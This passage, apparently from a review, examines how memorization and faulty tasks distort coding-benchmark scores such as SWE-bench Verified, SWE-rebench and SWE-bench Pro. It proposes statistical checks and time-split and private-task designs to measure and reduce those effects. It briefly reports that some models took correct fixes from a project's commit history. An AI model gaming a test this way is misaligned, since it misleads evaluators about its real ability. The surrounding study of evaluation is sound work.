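Wu and colleagues analysed 123 submissions made to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard up to October 2025. A submission pairs a model with an agent framework, the software that lets it search files and run commands. Among the top ten, the resolution rate was 5.2% to 11.8% lower on the clean tasks than on all 500. These drops are relative, so a fall from 80% to 72% would count as 10%.

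The drop was much larger on harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. On the 261 tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, which make up more than half the benchmark, no top-ten submission's score changed by more than 3.4%, and two scored slightly higher on the clean tasks. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, all ten scores dropped by between 20% and 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

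They also compared the best submission for each of 15 models and found that stronger models' scores generally fell less. The relative drop was 42.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, from 2025. They see this as a sign that newer models generalise better and that the benchmark still reflects real progress.

The published counts also allow a direct comparison between exposed and clean tasks:

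| Model | Exposed tasks solved | Clean tasks solved | Gap in points | Relative drop from full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 12.9% | 12.9 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 33.3% | 18.7 | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 15.4 | 17.6% |
| o3 | 71.9% | 58.9% | 13.0 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.5 | 10.3% |
| Claude 4 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 10.3 | 8.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | 81.0% | 74.7% | 6.3 | 5.2% |

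The best evidence for the benchmark is that the exposed tasks and the clean ones rank all 15 models in the same order, except that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. The two groups have no tasks in common, so remembering the exposed fixes can't explain which models do well on the clean ones. The models differ enormously in ability, which makes them easy to rank, and similar agreement among this year's closest rivals would be stronger evidence. But anyone who used SWE-bench Verified to decide whether one generation of models was better than the last would have reached the same answer from the clean tasks.

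The table is weaker evidence for the claim that memorization matters less each year. GPT-4 and o3 have almost the same gap in percentage points, but GPT-4's relative drop is three times as large because its starting score was so low. The gap narrowed for the last three models in the table, but Doubao-Seed is the extreme case, and the other five models from 2025 had relative drops of 8.7% to 14.7%.

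Even Doubao-Seed's gap could be chance. It solved 394 of the 500 tasks, including 264 of the 326 exposed ones and 130 of the 174 clean ones. The 95% margin of error on that 6.3-point gap is nearly eight points either way. On the one-to-four-hour tasks, it solved 10 of 17 exposed (59%) and 9 of 25 clean (36%), a 23-point gap with a margin of error of about 30 points. All ten leading submissions scored lower on the clean tasks in this group, but that doesn't settle whether the gap is real, because seven of them used Claude 4 models and all ten attempted largely the same few bugs.

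Filtering lowered scores more on Multi-SWE-bench, which applies the SWE-bench design to other programming languages. On its 128 Java tasks, the top ten submissions' success rates fell by 9.9% to 55.9% in relative terms. Llama 4 fell the most, from 20 of 128 tasks to 4 of 58, though two more successes would have reduced its drop to about a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader, went from 37 of 128 to 12 of 58, a drop of 28.4%. The task counts are small, but the drops are consistent enough that results from SWE-bench Verified shouldn't be generalized to other benchmarks.

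### Whether the clean tasks are harder

Clean tasks tend to be rated as taking longer than exposed ones, but all these comparisons assume that the two groups are otherwise alike. For the models with the most recent cutoffs, 29% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes are clean, compared with 60% of those rated at one to four hours. The method makes this likely because it counts a fix as present only if every part of it survives, and a long fix has more parts that developers might later change. Code that developers keep reorganising may also be harder to repair.

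Part of this bias is easy to correct. If the clean tasks had the same mix of time ratings as the full benchmark, Doubao-Seed's drop would shrink from 5.2% to about 1.6%, GPT-5's from 10.3% to 5.7%, and GPT-4's from 42.5% to about 33%. The correction is incomplete, because clean tasks could also be harder than exposed ones with the same time rating.

Extra difficulty could also produce the smaller relative drops in stronger models that Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. A weak model that can fix only easy bugs will lose a large share of its successes on a harder set, while a model that can fix nearly everything will lose few. This would happen even if none of the models had memorized anything.

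Other errors lead BenchChecker to count a contaminated task as clean. This would happen if a model had trained on an older copy of the project that still contained the fix, on the discussion around the issue, or on the downloadable benchmark file. Only about 3% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes were in The Stack v2 but gone from the project's last version before the cutoff, compared with around 10% for the Java benchmarks. A model trained on a project's entire history of changes would have seen nearly all the fixes. For such models, Wu and colleagues suggest excluding every task from any project the model has seen. On SWE-bench Verified that would leave no tasks, since every commercial model they tested had seen all 12 projects.

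The clean list grows from 128 tasks for Claude 3 to 174 for Claude 4, presumably because developers had rewritten more of the old code by Claude 4's later cutoff. This growth is also suspicious, because a later model has usually had more chances to see the old fixes.

The gap between exposed and clean tasks could overstate or understate the effect of memory, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Separating memory from difficulty requires giving a model the same bug in familiar and unfamiliar form, as researchers do when they disguise the code. Still, BenchChecker's results make it unlikely that exposure to surviving fixes accounts for most of a leading model's score, since these models solved 62% to 75% of the clean tasks.

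Filtering also makes scores less precise. With 174 tasks, a score of 75% has a margin of error of six or seven points, which is more than the difference between many leading models. The list also keeps any clean task with faulty tests, like those OpenAI found in its audit, so evaluators would need to remove those too.

### When the model has seen the answer

A model that has trained on a fix may still be unable to use it. Wu and colleagues found 30 exposed SWE-bench Verified tasks that all ten leading submissions failed. In 16 of them, the systems changed the wrong part of the code. For example, the fix for one Django task is a single line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but Doubao-Seed changed a function in the code for PostgreSQL databases. Most of the remaining failures were incomplete fixes.

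The opposite case, where a model succeeds, is harder to interpret. Several research teams have looked for signs of memorization by comparing successful patches with the developers' own. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DDBench*, tested ten models on 60 old bugs from 13 open-source distributed systems, which are programs that run as several cooperating processes, often on different machines. All 60 fixes are public. The researchers compared 204 successful patches with them and found that 44 had no line in common with the developers' change. They analysed the structure of another 155:

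| Relation to the developers' fix | Patches |
|---|---|
| Overlaps only in part | 90 |
| Different code with equivalent logic | 38 |
| No structural overlap, despite a shared line | 12 |
| Contains only part of the fix | 10 |
| Contains the whole fix, with additions | 5 |

They then inspected the 53 closest matches by hand. Of these, 47 came from six bugs. Each of those bugs has few natural fixes, so a programmer who had never seen the developers' version would probably write something similar.

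This is good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against memorization in general, since a model can reword a fix it remembers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule memorization out. *SWE Atlas* has a similar check on refactoring tasks, which involve reorganising code without changing its behaviour. For each successful patch, the researchers divided the number of added lines it shared with the reference change by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. But these averages could include a few exact copies among many original solutions, and a test for memorization needs to find those copies.

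Some newer models do copy on a large scale. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write 186 complete programs from specifications, each based on a public project. They measured overlap with the original code much as Liang and colleagues did, but with sequences of 12 tokens instead of five.

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and their highest figures were around 98%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33%. Newer models are not necessarily less likely to reproduce code they have seen, whatever has happened to the gap on SWE-bench Verified.

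Yet heavy copying did not reliably lead to success. On tasks where more than half the code matched, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on the rest, while Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher and Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. With only about 25 tasks in each heavily copied group, even the 9.6-point difference could easily be chance, and a moderate benefit could go unnoticed. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, close to Fable 5's 65.3%, although its overlap with the original code never exceeded 15%. A model can evidently do very well on public projects without reproducing their code. However, these tasks involve writing whole programs, and a few remembered lines can help much more on SWE-bench, where they can be the complete answer to a task.

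### Old bugs and newer ones

Models that rely on memory might do better on older bugs, because those fixes have had more time to spread. Yan and colleagues also tested this and found a correlation of −0.109 between the date of a fix and the success rate, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that success always falls as fixes get newer. The correlation between success and the project's popularity on GitHub was 0.014. Both are close to zero, but 60 bugs are too few to exclude a modest effect. The models may also have trained on nearly all of the fixes, in which case the date would make little difference.

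The argument goes back to the original SWE-bench paper, in which Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones, even when given the right files. ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the later tasks. GPT-4 was the exception. It solved 1.96% of the earlier tasks and none of the later ones, though the researchers tested it on only a quarter of the benchmark to save money. They took the overall result as a promising sign that models were unlikely to cheat by reproducing newer versions of a project.

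That was a reasonable reading in 2023, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Every model in the comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as one reason to think that contamination has a limited effect, in a study where one system resolves 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Results from models that almost always failed can't support that conclusion about a system that usually succeeds.

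### Screening by the companies themselves

Companies are better placed than outside researchers to filter, because they know what their models trained on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it advertised particular gains on the hardest programming work. Wu and colleagues had found the largest gap between exposed and clean tasks on that kind of work. The model scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

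In a footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic wrote that its memorization screens had flagged some of the problems in its SWE-bench evaluations, and that Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. The wording suggests that Anthropic published scores for all the problems and checked the margin separately. The blog post interprets it the same way, and criticises Anthropic for reporting 64.3% without identifying the flagged problems. SWE Atlas, however, describes the headline scores as excluding those problems.

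The footnote supports keeping the benchmark only for comparing two models from the same company. It gives no basis for comparing Opus 4.7 with a rival such as GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6% on the same benchmark, because the two models may have memorized different problems. An evaluator would need the list of problems flagged for each model and both models' scores on the problems that appear on neither list.

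## The case for fresh bugs fixed after training ended

A time split restricts a test to bugs whose fixes developers published after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorized those fixes because they didn't exist during its training, so an evaluator doesn't need to know which fixes it has memorized.

Testing models on bugs fixed after their training ended has become more attractive as scores on the old benchmarks approach 100%. In September, Claude Opus 5 had a score of 97% on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and six other models had 95% or more. A score of 97% leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged close to impossible because of faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have remembered details that those tasks leave out, and we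 can't tell which from the score.

### Which dates matter

Whether a bug counts as fixed after training ended depends on when its fix first became public, which is usually when a developer opened the pull request. The merge date can be misleading because a fix may sit in an open pull request for months. It doesn't matter when someone wrote the faulty code, since that code doesn't contain the fix.

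The date of the bug report matters less than the date of the fix. Suppose a user reports a bug in March, a model's training ends in June and a developer publishes the fix in September. The model can't have seen the published fix, but it may have seen the discussion, and Grosse's Django report shows that a discussion can contain a working fix. Some researchers therefore accept only bugs reported after the cutoff. This rule is stricter because a fix almost always comes after its report, and it leaves fewer bugs to test.

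The evaluator also has to know when the model's training ended. Companies don't always publish a cutoff, and a published one may not cover material they added in later training. The release date is a safer substitute because it is public and can't be earlier than the cutoff.

Each model has its own training cutoff, so the set of clean bugs differs between models. If one model's training ended in January and another's in June, a bug fixed in March is clean only for the first. A fair comparison of the two has to use bugs fixed after June, so adding a model with a later cutoff to a ranking reduces the number of bugs that can be used to compare all the models.

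### Checking Defects4J against 31 new bugs

Kang, Yoon and Yoo (2022) used an early time split in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers*. They gave bug reports to Codex, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write tests that would fail because of those bugs. It succeeded on 251 of 750 Defects4J bugs, or 33.5%. But the Defects4J bugs were older than July 2021, when Codex's training data ended.

Kang and colleagues therefore gathered 581 pull requests that developers had opened after July 2021 in 17 Java repositories. Of these, 435 added a test, and 84 of those had also been merged and addressed a single issue. In 31 of the 84, the developers' test failed before the merge and passed after it, and these bugs became the GitHub Recent Bugs (GHRB) benchmark. Codex reproduced ten of them, or 32%, which the researchers took as a sign that it was not simply remembering its training data.

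The close match with Defects4J is partly luck. With 31 bugs, a score of 32% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so a sizeable drop could have gone unnoticed. The mix of projects also affected the score. Codex reproduced none of the 13 bugs from Checkstyle, a tool that checks Java code, because Checkstyle's tests depend on external files that Codex had no access to. It reproduced ten of the other 18.

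A better comparison uses only the projects in both sets, Gson, jsoup and the Jackson family. There, Codex reproduced 103 of 240 old bugs (43%) and 6 of 11 new ones (55%). Eleven bugs are too few to prove much, but the results show no sign that Codex depended on memory.

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models in a follow-up, *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction*. The open model StarCoder reached 70% of Codex's performance on Defects4J and 90% on GHRB. Codex had reproduced only ten GHRB bugs, so the difference between 70% and 90% on GHRB is two bugs.

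Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications*, expanded GHRB to 76 bugs from 16 repositories. They used pull requests opened after September 2021, the training cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That cutoff didn't apply to StarCoder, which came out in 2023, so they searched its training data directly.

The researchers searched StarCoder's training data for 345 Defects4J bugs. For 59% of them, the data contained at least 90% of the text of the test or the buggy method. Some matches ended exactly where the fix began, which suggests that StarCoder had trained on the corrected version. The researchers then searched for the oldest GHRB tests and found no overlap above 66%. A search like this is stronger evidence than the date of a fix, but outsiders can't run one on a commercial model's training data. GHRB has no update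 schedule, although the team published its scripts so that others could add bugs.

### Collecting a year of Java bugs

Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024) automated more of the collection for *GitBug-Java*. Many GitHub projects include instructions for running their tests automatically after each change. The researchers' tool, described in *GitBug-Actions* (2023), follows those instructions on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to work out by hand how to build each project.

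The tool could run the tests of 1,363 out of 66,042 repositories. It then checked 51,276 commits from January to October 2023 and found 508 that looked like bug fixes, of which 348 changed source code. Of those, 228 gave the same test results five times in a row without an internet connection. Two of the researchers inspected the 228 and removed 29, mostly because the commit only reorganised code or added a feature. That left 199 bugs from 55 repositories.

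The automated steps took about 166 hours of computing time, whereas BugsInPy took its team 831 hours of work. But the bugs are less varied than you would expect from the number of repositories, because more than half come from two projects. Traccar, a GPS vehicle-tracking system, accounts for 81 and jsoup for 29.

When Silva and colleagues began collecting bugs in November 2023, their bugs were newer than the training data of every prominent model. Current models have later cutoffs and may have trained on all 199 fixes. The researchers estimated that the same method could supply about 240 bugs a year, but a benchmark stays fresh only if someone keeps collecting new bugs.

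### Benchmarks that keep growing

Two projects from 2025 apply this idea to SWE-bench's format. The hardest step to automate is installing each project as it was when the bug existed, with the right versions of its dependencies.

To build SWE-bench-Live, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, used an AI agent that reads a project's setup files, installs the project and keeps trying until its tests run. They also restricted the installer to software versions available on the date of the buggy code, since newer versions often break old programs. They started with 2,609 popular Python repositories and obtained 1,319 tasks from 93 of them, all based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. They planned monthly updates, and by June 2025 SWE-bench-Live (2025) had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories.

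Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built the larger *SWE-rebench* at the cloud company Nebius. They started with about 450,000 pull requests and used a language model to write installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, mainly for training coding agents. They selected 294 of these as a benchmark.

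The SWE-rebench leaderboard records when developers opened each issue and pull request, lets visitors choose a range of dates, and marks a model's score in red if the range includes tasks from before that model's release. The Nebius team runs every model itself, five times per task, normally with the same agent framework. This removes a weakness of SWE-bench's leaderboard, where each company chooses its own setup.

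The batches are small, however. The February 2026 window on SWE-rebench (2026) has 57 tasks. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update replaced monthly batches with a single set of 110 tasks from March to May. Andriushchenko (2026) reports in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* that the full collection had reached 860 tasks by June.

| Benchmark | Bugs or tasks | Dates covered | Margin of error at a 50% score |
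|---|---|---|---|
| GHRB, first version | 31 | After July 2021 | ±18 points |
| GHRB, expanded | 76 | After September 2021 | ±11 points |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | January–October 2023 | ±7 points |
| SWE-bench-Live, first release | 1,319 | January 2024–April 2025 | ±3 points |
| SWE-rebench, one month | 57 | February 2026 | ±13 points |
| SWE-rebench, larger batch | 110 | March–May 2026 | ±9 points |

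### Whether models do worse on newer bugs

Models score much lower on these benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. Using the OpenHands agent framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, with the same settings. SWE-rebench shows a gap too:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | SWE-rebench window |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.7% | 21.3% | March–April 2025 |
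| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | March–April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | March–April 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% | February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 60.7% | February 2026 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 62.8% | February 2026 |

The 2025 rows are more reliable because Badertdinov and colleagues ran the models on both benchmarks themselves. The 2026 SWE-bench Verified scores are the companies' own figures, collected by Steel.dev, and the companies may have used more favourable settings.

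Scores mostly don't fall within each new benchmark as the tasks pass a model's cutoff, though they should if memorization caused most of this gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the SWE-bench-Live fixes from 2024 but very few from 2025. Its success rate dipped slightly on issues from late 2024, recovered on those from early 2025, and showed no clear trend overall.

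SWE-rebench gave a similar result. Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 models or settings on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April. Nine did slightly better on the newer tasks. Only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. That drop could easily be chance, since the batches contained 117 and 105 tasks, judging by the published percentages.

These comparisons can't rule out memorization on SWE-bench Verified. Its fixes are older and have had more time to spread, and anyone can download them paired with their issues. A 2024 fix in a less famous project may have appeared in the training data only once. But the results suggest that ordinary exposure to a project's recent history gave these models little help.

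### Harder bugs or less memory

Much of the gap between old and new benchmarks probably comes from difficulty. The average SWE-bench-Live fix changes 3.3 files and 103 lines, while most SWE-bench Verified fixes change a single file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live bugs whose fixes changed fewer than five lines in one file, which is higher than its overall score on SWE-bench Verified. It solved less than 10% of the bugs whose fixes covered three or more files or over 100 lines.

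The new tasks are also less reliable. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-rebench has 21,000 tasks, too many to screen by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate the reviewers, and it agreed with them on whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Some SWE-rebench tasks are therefore probably unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the skill of the model being tested, as the researchers acknowledge.

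In February 2026 the team began adding, for some tasks, the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call directly, so that a correct solution wouldn't fail because it used a different name. It also removed a limit of 80 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.6, which AI-Radar had reported at 51.7% on the January tasks, scored 65.3% on the February ones, and GLM-5 went from 42.1% to 62.8%. Neither model can have improved that much in a month, so the changes in the rules and the batch of bugs moved the scores as much as memorization is supposed to.

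Comparing old and new bugs from the same repositories removes some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues picked out the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 23% of them, roughly half its score on SWE-bench Verified, so unfamiliar projects can't explain the whole drop. Liang and colleagues found a similar decline when they asked models to name the faulty file for newer issues.

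The two sets still differ. None of the 216 newer tasks comes from Django, which supplied more than a third of the original SWE-bench, and 85 come from the plotting library Matplotlib. The newer tasks also lack the human screening.

Zhang and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same 216 tasks. Claude did slightly better on them than on tasks from other projects (23% against 19%), which they saw as a sign that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories. That difference is within its margin of error of about six points. But SWE-bench's projects are on average three times as large as the others, and agents usually do worse on large projects, so familiarity may have helped by more than four points.

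A second model provides a stronger control. Suppose model A's cutoff falls between an old batch of bugs and a new one, while model B's cutoff is earlier than both. If the new bugs are harder, both models' scores should fall. If A remembered the old fixes, its score should fall further than B's:

memory effect = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

The two models should be about equally capable, because harder bugs can affect a weak model and a strong one differently.

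Badertdinov and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test with two releases of DeepSeek-V3. The December 2024 release, which predates both batches, scored 19.1% on the January tasks and 21.9% on the March–April ones. The March 2025 release scored 21.7% and 21.3%. The formula gives a memory effect of 3.2 points, but the margin of error from variation between repeated runs alone is about five points. DeepSeek may also have finished collecting data for the March release before January, in which case there would be no memory effect to find. The test is sound, but it needs published training cutoffs and far more tasks.

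### How many bugs are enough

For a score p on n bugs, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model fixes 50% of the bugs, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for GitBug-Java's 199 bugs and 18 for the original GHRB's 31. The real uncertainty is greater when many of the bugs come from one project, because those bugs tend to be easy or hard for the same reasons.

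SWE-rebench reports Claude Opus 4.6's February score as 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points, which readers could easily misinterpret. That error covers only how much the score varied when the team repeated the same 57 tasks. For a different set of 57 bugs, the margin is about 12 points, which is larger than the nine-point range containing the leaderboard's top 22 systems.

Running two models on the same bugs makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which they disagree affect the result. Even so, if they disagree on ten of 57 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 11 points. Comparing one model's results on old and new bugs takes many more tasks, because the two batches share no bugs. For a margin of five points, each batch would need about 770 tasks, which would take more than a year to collect at February's rate.

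Supporters of fresh bugs can reply that automated collection solves this problem, given enough time and money. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several newer benchmarks built this way, including SWE-Bench++, with 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories in 11 programming languages. But a large total helps only if enough of the tasks are newer than the model under test. Evaluators would also have to keep running older models on new tasks, but SWE-rebench regularly retires older models, and most of the models and tools it lists have no score for February 2026.

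### New code that isn't new

Recent code isn't necessarily original, since even new repositories contain code copied from older ones. Recent bugs in established projects are also surrounded by older code. Lee and colleagues considered some overlap between the GHRB tests and StarCoder's training data inevitable, because the projects existed before the cutoff.

A model may have seen an older copy of a fix made after its training ended, because developers carry fixes from one project to another and sometimes correct the same mistake in several places over several years. A benchmark that splits bugs by date should therefore include a search for older copies of each fix. Overlap in the surrounding code doesn't mean that a model has seen the fix.

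Publishing a fresh bug also limits how long it is useful as a test, because later models can be trained on it. SWE-rebench released its leaderboard tasks for download in July 2025, and its 294 original benchmark tasks are part of a dataset that Nebius offers for training agents. A company that trains on that dataset can no longer use those tasks as a test. The leaderboard therefore needs new tasks and flags the old ones separately for each model.

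Even if a bug was fixed after a model's training ended, the fix is public by the time of the test, so an agent with web access could look it up. The SWE-rebench team therefore turns off web search in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex coding agent. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that its solutions hadn't relied on searches beyond the task's repository.

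## The case for private code and newly written tasks

Fresh bugs protect a test from memorization only until later models train on their fixes. A stricter view is that a test is safe only if nobody has published its answers. Supporters of this view have tried using real bugs from companies' closed repositories and new tasks that engineers write for the test.

OpenAI moved toward this view when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It called privately written tests "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary" and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which is partly private, until it had such tests. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks, not memorization.

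### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected the 1,865 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* from 41 repositories for Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The tasks work like those in SWE-bench but are larger, with reference fixes averaging 107 lines across four files. They include new features as well as bugs.

| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
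|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use the code, but anyone who distributes software built on it must release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this requirement to deter companies from training commercial models on the code.

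A licence doesn't hide the code, though. The fixes behind the held-out tasks are as public as the others, and Scale keeps secret only which ones it chose. Keeping the selection secret stops a company from training on Scale's task file but not on the projects themselves. Only the commercial part, which Scale bought from startups, uses code that model developers could not have downloaded.

Models did worse on the startups' code. The public scores below come from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task, which makes them the closest match for the commercial runs.

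| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The gap is larger than the margin of error of four or five points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it could be due to chance for the other three models.

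Scale has interpreted the gap in two ways. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of navigating a company's code. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, presents the commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise to code they haven't seen. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two parts come from different projects and the startups' tasks may be harder.

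### How the public tasks held up

The licences seem to have worked only partly. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and had found no complete fix for any Pro task. But by April 2026 the company was attaching a note to GPT-5.5's score on the public tasks that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

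The best score on the 731 public tasks also rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models and looser limits on steps and cost each account for some of that increase. The 23.3% came from a run with the 50-step limit. With 250 steps and no limit on cost, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the tasks instead of 17.6%, according to the results page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The agent framework probably matters too, since no model on Scale's own leaderboard has scored above 61.5%.

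The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models took the correct fix from the project's commit history. An evaluator can prevent this by deleting the later commits.

Scale could help sort out these explanations. If companies had trained on the 731 published tasks, scores should have risen faster on those than on the 858 held-out ones. With that many tasks in each part, a difference of about five points would be hard to explain by chance. Deng and colleagues set the held-out tasks aside for this comparison, but Scale hasn't released any scores on them and says it won't put them on its public leaderboards.

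### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

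OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The other 445 tasks didn't get this closer review, so neither count includes faults the filter missed.

Many of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description, as in SWE-bench Verified. Others had misleading descriptions, or tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

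Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent faulty tasks by having people rewrite each issue, list the requirements, supply any function names that the tests expected, and check the tests. The requirements and names made a large difference, as GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% without them. Yet nearly a third of the tasks were still faulty.

The audit also makes the top score harder to interpret. A model that scores 80.3% leaves 144 tasks unsolved. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them with tests that were too easy to pass. The faults in the other 170 or so should have made those tasks harder, yet the model must have passed at least roughly 26 of them. As with SWE-bench Verified, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model had memorized the fixes or the review was too strict.

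OpenAI audited only the public part. Scale built the commercial tasks by the same process, so they probably have similar faults. Keeping tasks private stops models from learning the answers, but it doesn't fix bad tests, and fewer people can spot them.

### Bugs from inside Google

A company can also test an agent on bugs from its own records. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested one on 178 bugs that Google's developers had fixed in the summer of 2024. Employees had reported 78 of them, and automated tools had reported the other 100. Half of those 100 were faults such as memory errors, and the other half were tests that passed or failed depending on the order in which they ran.

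The researchers excluded fixes of 150 lines or more, reports that relied on screenshots, and bugs whose tests gave inconsistent results. They also removed any bug whose test required a name or piece of text that nobody could infer from the report or the code. The Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified was unfair for this reason.

Their agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and had five commands, for reading files, searching, editing, running tests and finishing. It made 20 separate attempts at each bug, each with up to 25 steps. The researchers counted a bug as plausibly fixed if any attempt passed the tests. They then read the passing patches and counted a patch as valid only if it did the same thing as the developers' fix.

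| Source of the report | Bugs | Passed the tests | Valid fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Tools that detect memory errors and similar faults | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Tool that detects order-dependent tests | 50 | 68% | 24% |

The private tests in the last row were also too easy to pass. The researchers checked each patch using only the test order that had exposed the bug, so a patch could pass without removing the underlying dependence. The agent's patches passed for 34 of the 50 bugs, but only 12 were valid fixes.

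The low figure for employees' reports may have more to do with finding the faulty code than with fixing it. Automated reports usually explained how to reproduce the failure. Among bugs the agent failed to fix, it edited the right file in 53.8% of its attempts when the report was automated, compared with 3.5% when an employee had reported the bug.

Rondon and colleagues also compared SWE-bench with a broader sample of 2,000 Google bugs. Only 18% of Google's reports contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. About 40% of Google's fixes were under 100 lines, while almost all of SWE-bench's were. Google's fixes were spread over more files and several programming languages. These differences would lower a model's score even if it had never seen a SWE-bench fix, so a lower score on company bugs than on public ones doesn't measure memorization.

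The study reports no such drop because the researchers didn't run their agent on SWE-bench. Google's bugs were also private only to outsiders, since Google develops Gemini. The researchers say they chose the dates of the fixes partly to avoid contamination, so they relied on a time split as well as secrecy.

Other firms now license private code for testing. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs on tasks from companies' production code. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, but there were only ten tasks, and its score could easily differ by 20 points or more on a different ten.

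### Tasks written from scratch

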